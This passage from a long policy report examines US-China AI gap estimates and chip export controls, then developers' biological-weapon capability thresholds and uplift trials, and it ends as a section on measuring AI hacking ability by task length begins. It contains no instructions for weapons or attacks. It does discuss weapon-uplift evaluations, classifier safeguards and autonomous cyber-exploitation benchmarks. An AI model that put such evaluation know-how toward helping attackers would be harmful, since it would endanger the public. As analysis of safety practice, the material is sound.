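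Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, instead compared the best model from each country. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that in September a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, a gap of about 3%. If the maximum is 100, the DeepSeek model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Percentage gaps between scores shrink as models approach a test's maximum. Comparing only the best models also leaves out the fact that just three of the top fifteen were Chinese.

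The gap on this measure had still narrowed markedly. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it had averaged 10 to 15% over the year before June. An American official could cite the 3% figure as a reason for alarm, while the state newspaper China Daily reported it as good news in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

By late November the reports had changed direction. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and gave scores of 65 for the American side and 47 for the Chinese on the Artificial Analysis index, another ranking of general ability. The reports differed because Artificial Analysis uses different tests from LiveBench and because any gap is smallest just after a strong Chinese release and largest just after a strong American one,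 not because Chinese AI had collapsed in eight weeks. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, although the model had not changed.

Tests by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, according to the Russian edition of Inc. This was one of the less optimistic estimates of Chinese progress. In the same tests, the model cost less to run than a small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

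For many buyers, price matters more than a few months' lead in capability. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes a test in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. A budget model from OpenAI cost $4.35, so low prices are not exclusive to Chinese models. There is no capability gap to measure on a task like this, and a country could lead in the use of AI without having the best model.

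### Hardening through export controls

For years the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike the earlier goal, this one sets no threshold, so officials could not conclude from any measurement of the gap that the policy had succeeded.

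The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls that October, barring sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them to China. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded with the H800, a version with slower connections between chips that fell just within the limits. New rules a year later covered the H800, so Nvidia designed the H20, which was weaker still. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule extending licensing requirements to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May.

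The same people often made the assessment and the policy. Transformer, citing a WIRED investigation, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan as central to the controls. All three had ties to a few overlapping research centres and government offices, and Matheny had been a member of Schmidt's commission. As a result, few of the people carrying out the policy were independent of the assessment behind it, though this does not make their judgment wrong.

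Companies also came to rely on the idea of a race, but used it to support opposing policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Robert Kahn had earlier said that Japan was spending five times as much. Each company drew the conclusion that suited its business, much as the armed services had in Van Evera's examples, and all of them assumed that the race was real.

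However, the critics and the believers do not divide neatly by their interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, as Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research institutes that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's controls.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and in July it said it would allow them again. In December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. If new evidence caused the July reversal, something about the chip, or about China's ability to replace it, should have changed in those three months. Officials did argue that banning American chips would help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, but they could have said the same in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reversal more convincingly when he said the chips had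 been part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. China had raised the cost of the controls, which is C in the decision rule given earlier, while the estimate of the threat stayed the same.

American officials also disagreed about what the race was for. Biden's advisers wanted to deny China computing power because they feared it would reach AGI first. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until 2026, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and selling chips to China helps achieve that. The belief in a race survived this change of goal, much as Kahn's budget had survived his change of enemy in 1983.

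The latest changes also look political. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the administration restricted shipments of advanced chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies had been using such chips remotely. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. He had held back on stricter limits before his trip to China, saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, attributed the new curbs to divisions within the administration.

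### Whether DeepSeek's model could count against the controls

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek said training had cost about $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1 and left out research, staff and chip purchases. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison that a trade magazine had already used for the Fifth Generation project.

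Critics said R1 proved the controls were useless, or even that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which were legal to sell until October 2023, and that its founder had named the chip ban, not money, as his main problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued within days that R1 made the controls more important.

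R1's release was, by itself, weak evidence about whether the controls were working. A neutral analyst who was 60% confident that they were might have given a Chinese company a 50% chance of producing a model like R1 by early 2025 if the controls were working, and a 70% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, so her confidence should have fallen from 60% to about 52%. Critics were right to count R1 as evidence against the controls working, but it was much too weak to justify their certainty. Supporters who became more confident after R1 needed some other reason, and the founder's complaint about chips gave them a fair one.

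The controls were meant to limit computing power, so it makes more sense to start with that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, uses figures from the research group IFP. The leading American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about thirteen months, but that Chinese companies recover six and a half of those months through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The remaining gap of about six and a half months is close to the one Epoch AI observes.

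If IFP is right, the controls could have worked even if Chinese models are good. But the controls cannot account for the whole difference in computing power, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

In October 2026 Robert Lea, the analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, took the narrowing gap as a reason to doubt the controls. In November Ahmed listed the controls among the reasons Chinese companies might fall behind. Neither had a measure of how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. IFP's account, however, can be checked against what happens next. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and block suspected distillers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data they collect by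 90 to 99%. If that lasts, and if distillation does save Chinese companies six months, the gap should widen over the next year towards thirteen months.

### How well the missile-gap analogy fits

In a 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl compared talk of an "AI gap" to the missile gap. They granted that China was a real threat, but pointed out that America and its partners dominated the supply of chips, influential research and talent. They also cited the engineer Missy Cummings, who had warned that AI is easy to fake and that a country might spend heavily to match an ability its rival did not have.

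Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, updated the argument in December 2026. She found that most of the advantages Americans often credit to China were overstated. She thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for general patterns. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but almost two-thirds of it goes to industry, and electricity is little use for AI without chips. China's population produces a great deal of data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and laboratories in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

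Qian cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of China's researchers are staying at home. These claims can both be true, because researchers who have already moved to America may stay there while fewer new graduates leave China. America would then keep its present advantage in talent for some time and lose it slowly.

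The missile-gap analogy is weakest for the claim that China is close behind the United States. Most of the Soviet missiles forecast in 1960 never existed, whereas Chinese models exist and anyone can test them. Since 2023 they have never trailed American ones by more than fourteen months on Epoch AI's index, so an analyst who called China a serious competitor in 2021 was largely right. The analogy applies much better to the claim that Beijing is running a crash programme to reach AGI first, because many Americans now infer what Beijing will do from how many engineers and power stations it has, as analysts once inferred what Moscow would do from Soviet factories.

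Defenders of the assessment can also point out that American forecasts of Soviet forces ran low for years after the missile gap. They have other good arguments. Chinese companies keep producing strong models with far fewer chips, which suggests that they could do a great deal with more. The Chinese army does not need AGI, or even the best model, to make use of AI, so a seven-month gap offers little protection against military uses. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had adapted an open model from Meta, an American company, for military work.

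The defenders' third point is that AI capabilities are hard to observe. Rendall and his colleagues, who oppose racing, admit that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A Chinese laboratory could have a better model than any it has released. But ChinaTalk finds that American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to its estimate of the American lead. A secret state project might not follow this pattern. But anyone who assumes that a hidden model could be arbitrarily strong is again assuming the worst case, and no test of a released model can lower their estimate.

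The defenders also cite distillation as evidence. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quotes them calling the activity "aggressive, malicious and targeted". Anthropic has described a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these companies and so has an interest in the subject, but its account is consistent with the agencies' warning. The distillation is strong evidence that Chinese companies want to keep up and will break rules to do so. It is also evidence that they depend on American models, and they will find it hard to overtake the American companies by copying them.

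Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. His opponents can reply that, under the decision rule given earlier, even the 15% in the example above would justify almost any precaution if losing the race would mean permanent domination by a dictatorship. His argument changes that calculation because the precaution itself could do great harm. An American sprint could start the Chinese one it was meant to beat, and both countries might then neglect safety.

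### American intentions as seen from China

Chinese officials have their own doctrine about the United States. In March 2023, five months after the export controls came into force, Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political system, and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

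Chinese officials can quote American texts as readily as Americans quote China's 2017 AI plan. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a strategy in which democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then accept liberal democracy in return for AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military force. A Chinese analyst who treated this as government policy would be reading too much into one executive's essay, but the inference would be understandable, because the United States had restricted China's access to chips and Sullivan had said he wanted the largest possible lead.

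The American wording has affected the debate inside China. Samm Sacks, an American scholar, attended a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". If Beijing starts a national AGI programme, that alone will not show whether the Americans were right or helped to bring it about.

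### The pacing debate and the talks with China

The assessment became the main objection to slowing AI development in 2026. After a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, arguing for a slower, more controlled pace. But he limited how far the slowdown should go, writing that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". David Sacks had already drawn a harsher conclusion from a similar estimate, putting the American lead at six to nine months and saying that "every month counts".

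Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and no one had a clear answer. Sullivan's 2022 aim has a similar problem. Without a number, people can use "get ahead first" to object to any regulation, however far ahead the United States is.

ChinaTalk questions the assumption that China would continue at full speed if America slowed down. If American laboratories halved their pace for a year, they would make six months of progress at the old rate. If Chinese laboratories made twelve, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month. But if half of China's progress comes from following the Americans, and that half slowed with them, Chinese laboratories would make 6 + 3 = 9 months of progress, and the lead would shrink only to four months. Holding finished models back for safety testing might reduce the lead even less, because Chinese companies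 would have to wait longer for models to copy.

The argument depends on how much of China's progress is borrowed, which nobody knows well. It also weakens if the crackdown on distillation succeeds, because companies that had learned to manage without American models would not slow down when those models did. But it answers Amodei's point with an estimate that others can test, which much of the earlier debate lacked.

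Meanwhile, Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said both leaders had accepted the phrase. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents.

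In a speech on 10 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to share methods of testing models before release. He also said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to co-ordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

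The following day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is broader and vaguer, with Xi urging that AI "remains under human control". In the CNBC interview, Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

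## AI and biological weapons: capability thresholds at AI developers, 2023–2026

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have worked on the assumption that a sufficiently capable model could help people with little training make a biological weapon. Unlike the analysts who worried about Soviet missiles, these developers build the technology they fear and can test it whenever they like, but they cannot easily measure how much it would help someone make a weapon.

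In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already supply some of the knowledge an attacker would lack. He saw a substantial risk, based on a simple extrapolation, that systems would supply the rest within two or three years. His forecast ran to 2025 or 2026, so we can now compare it with the evidence.

### From a fear to a rule

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 company post, describes the principle as "if-then" commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer must apply stricter safeguards.

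Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, the level that matters most for biology, includes access controls, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

The table summarises the current thresholds. Anthropic's come from the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

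| Threshold | What the model could do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop a new weapon | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
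| OpenAI, High | Give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

None of these definitions specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", so two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

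OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents a developer from justifying each release by comparing it with the previous one. But a model would still count as dangerous even if anyone could get the same help free from another company's model.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, on the grounds that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. In the July 2026 version of its policy, it says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide the matter. That is understandable when models change every few months, but Jervis advised writing down what would count as evidence before seeing it.

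### The studies of 2024

The first large experiments on uplift assessed participants' written work. In a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, published in January 2024, twelve teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for feasibility and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

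OpenAI published its own study the same month. It asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a set of questions about creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and of the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists' gain was larger, although the concern had been that AI would help novices.

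These studies were fair evidence that the models of 2023 gave little help with planning. They gave no evidence on whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory, and those models are long out of date.

### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic moved from monitoring capabilities to applying stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a model to be released with ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so.

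One of Anthropic's reasons was a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic said in the system card, the technical report published with the model, that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable, while about five times would be significant. The result was below 2.8, but with so few participants it was too close for Anthropic to be confident that the risk was acceptable.

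OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company wrote in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it chose to treat the model as High. According to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

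The British planners of the 1930s came to expect a figure they had at first only prepared for. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this mistake, at least at first, by saying that they were taking a precaution and not reporting a finding. But they had also reversed the burden of proof, so that a developer now needed evidence of safety to leave safeguards off, whereas before 2025 it had needed evidence of danger to add them.

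### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether models help novices with laboratory work came from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

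The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had no instructor or written protocols. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

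| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate expected when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

On the main measure, the group with models did very slightly worse, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The forecasters had overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help them.

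Elsewhere the models seem to have helped a little. Their users finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under that model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate hindrance, and 2.62, a more than twofold improvement (the 95% credible interval). The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, so there is no sign that small gains at each step compounded into a large one.

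So few people completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If models doubled the odds, the trial would therefore have found nothing 64% of the time. If they made no difference, it would have found nothing about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

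0.64 / 0.95 ≈ 0.67

An analyst who began by thinking a doubling as likely as no effect should lower her probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.27 / 0.95, or about 0.28, so the same starting probability should fall to about 22%. As a test for a doubling, the trial was about as informative as the poor search for weapons sites in the opening example. It was much better evidence against a very large effect, though the hints of progress on the smaller steps are slight evidence of some effect.

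The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They also had little practice with AI, and four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

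The models the participants used included Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3. The trial is therefore some evidence that the danger in May 2025 was smaller than the company feared. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had moved on to newer models, for which no comparable trial seems to have been published. The researchers warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

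### Whether models can supply laboratory skill

The trial bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study the history of biological weapons, have long argued that governments overrate the danger of published information. Vogel found that the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus had depended on techniques that the laboratory had developed over many years, although many commentators took it as proof that anyone could follow the recipe.

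Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compared state bioweapons programmes with the one run by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. She concluded that money, equipment and documents were not enough without stable teams, good management and time to learn from failure. On this view, a chatbot adds to the information a would-be attacker already has, but does not provide the team, management or time he would need.

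Critics reply that much of what people call tacit knowledge simply hasn't been written down. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in 2025 that many of the necessary skills can be put into words, and that models could already do this. The Virology Capabilities Test, published the same year, consists of questions about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. If the experts' advantage lay in practical experience, a model that outscores them on practical problems seems to have absorbed some of what that experience teaches.

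Hong and colleagues found some support for each side. Participants with and without AI models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if people learn technique by watching. Over the weeks, participants who had models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. But more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because learning it traditionally requires a mentor.

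The task most people failed was assembling DNA, which required choosing the right sequences and materials. That knowledge is largely explicit, and the models often got it wrong. Better models should therefore be able to remove one of the main obstacles in 2025. This weakens Vogel's argument as a forecast, but it does not affect Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about teams and organisation, because the trial tested only individuals.

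### The estimates of 2026

Anthropic has kept much the same threshold for known weapons since 2024, when *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described a model that could "meaningfully assist" someone. It has reworded the threshold for novel weapons more than once. In March 2025 that threshold was a model that could substantially uplift a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026 it has been a model that could replace one of the world's leading specialists through the whole process of developing a weapon. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, notes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic called the latest change a clarification.

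Two weeks after that change, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. The first part of that judgment seems close to the wording of March 2025. A reader comparing Anthropic's verdicts over time cannot tell how much of the difference comes from changes in the models and how much from changes in the definition. Anthropic says the new definition describes the danger better, and it may be right.

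On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Since the weights are identical, the 15-point difference in scores reflects OpenAI's rules about answering, not a difference in knowledge.

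OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Rosalind's was 85.0%, and this worst-case assumption put the model above the 80% guideline for High capability. The assumption is much safer than assuming perfect concealment, because OpenAI published the scores with and without it, so readers can see that it adds less than seven points. With the same adjustment, the model exceeded the guidelines in three of four evaluations. OpenAI cautions that these evaluations measure particular abilities, not the whole capacity to cause harm.

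By this measure, the estimate has risen since July 2025, when OpenAI acted as a precaution without definitive evidence. Amodei's forecast looks more accurate now than it did after the 2024 studies. But in the laboratory trial, models that scored well on written tests gave novices little practical help, so the 2026 scores alone cannot settle the question.

### What would lower the safeguards

Developers add safeguards when they can't rule out a danger, but it is hard to find a stated result that would let them remove those safeguards. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and names no test result that would let it reduce them. OpenAI's table of thresholds sets out when safeguards begin but doesn't include a result that would end them.

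A trial large enough to rule out the danger would be slow and expensive. If about 6% of unaided novices can complete the core tasks, researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI help. That is five times the size of the 2025 trial, which took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working. Results for a particular model will probably be published after its successor is released.

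There is a good case for accepting this asymmetry. A successful attack could kill a great many people and could not be undone, whereas a company can quickly relax a classifier. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for the dangers the company tracks. Under the decision rule given earlier, a very large L justifies a precaution with small downsides even when p is tiny. No practicable trial could then lower the estimate of p enough to change the decision, so calling the safeguards permanent would be more candid than suggesting that they depend on the next test.

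The burden of this precaution falls mainly on scientists. OpenAI's main model does not answer nearly three in ten questions on the company's risk test, including some that people working on vaccines would ask. With Rosalind, OpenAI kept the estimate and changed who gets access. It requires organisations to show a legitimate purpose and to control which of their staff use the model. OpenAI thereby lowers C without claiming that p has fallen.

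The argument from low cost does not extend to OpenAI's Critical threshold, because halting development would cost a company billions. That decision therefore depends on whether the estimate is right. The definitions concerning novel weapons matter most for the decision and are also the hardest to test, because a study would have to measure whether a model can do the work of a leading specialist. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, a newsletter article, says that Anthropic acknowledges growing uncertainty about its thresholds, especially in biology. OpenAI has since used the phrase "cannot rule out" about a model's cyber capabilities too.

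### Rules loosened without new evidence about biology

Safeguards have loosened as well as tightened. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its earlier policies to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations by itself.

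Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That may be true, but the argument depends on what rivals do and would apply equally whatever the tests showed about biology. The company still says it would delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances, such as if it had a clear lead. But it defines such models by their ability to automate AI research, so a finding about biological weapons would not by itself trigger that commitment.

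In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The rewrite left the existing ASL-3 protections in place.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 likewise lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team and divided the work, including that on biological risks, among other units, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, on a Russian technology site. The next day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the framework was under revision because of events in cybersecurity. The company has since asked for more proof before release, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk*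 (2026), posted on 18 November, that it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Legislators have begun to build on these company policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A developer that makes a precise promise therefore takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, yet a test result could show a promise to be unnecessary only if the promise is precise.

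## AI cyber capability: forecasts overtaken by events, 2025–2026

In November 2025 British government testers estimated that the length of hacking task an AI model could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. Within six months they had replaced that estimate with a faster one, and two new models had done better than either estimate predicted. Evidence arrived quickly because testers can see directly whether a model has broken into a computer, whereas finding out whether a model can help a novice grow a virus takes months and many people in a laboratory. Most of the evidence showed that the forecasts had been too low.

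### "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and its critics

The security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and American officials used the comparison for decades. In October 2012, Defence Secretary Leon Panetta described a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

Several scholars thought such warnings were greatly exaggerated. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war has to be violent, political and a means to an end, and that no known cyber attack had been all three. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) argued that an attacker gains little by blacking out a city without troops to exploit the confusion, because engineers will restore the power. Sean Lawson, in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), studied how people had behaved in blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of the Second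 World War. He found them much steadier than writers of cyber scenarios assumed, just as Titmuss had found Londoners steadier than expected.

Another sceptical argument was about labour. Jon Lindsay's 2013 study of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, stressed how much skill, money and intelligence about the target the attack had needed. Few governments could assemble a team capable of such an attack, and criminal gangs were unlikely to.

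By 2025 the sceptics had been more accurate about catastrophic cyberattacks, although ordinary cybercrime had become very costly. AI threatens only part of their case. If a model can do the work of a skilled team, Lindsay's constraint weakens and many more people can attempt a serious attack. Gartzke's objection still stands, because making attacks easier does not necessarily make them more decisive.

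### Measuring hacking by the length of the task

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, studied more than thirty AI systems in its first two years. Its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains its main measure of hacking ability, the time horizon. Staff give a model self-contained tasks in which it must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used specialists' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

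Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. It could sometimes finish longer tasks, but less than 80% of the time.

If the horizon doubles every d months, then

growth in a year = 2^(12/d)

The table applies this to the institute's two estimates, taking 16 minutes as the starting point.

| Doubling time | Date of estimate | Growth in a year | 16 minutes becomes | Time to reach 8 hours |
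|---|---|---|---|---|
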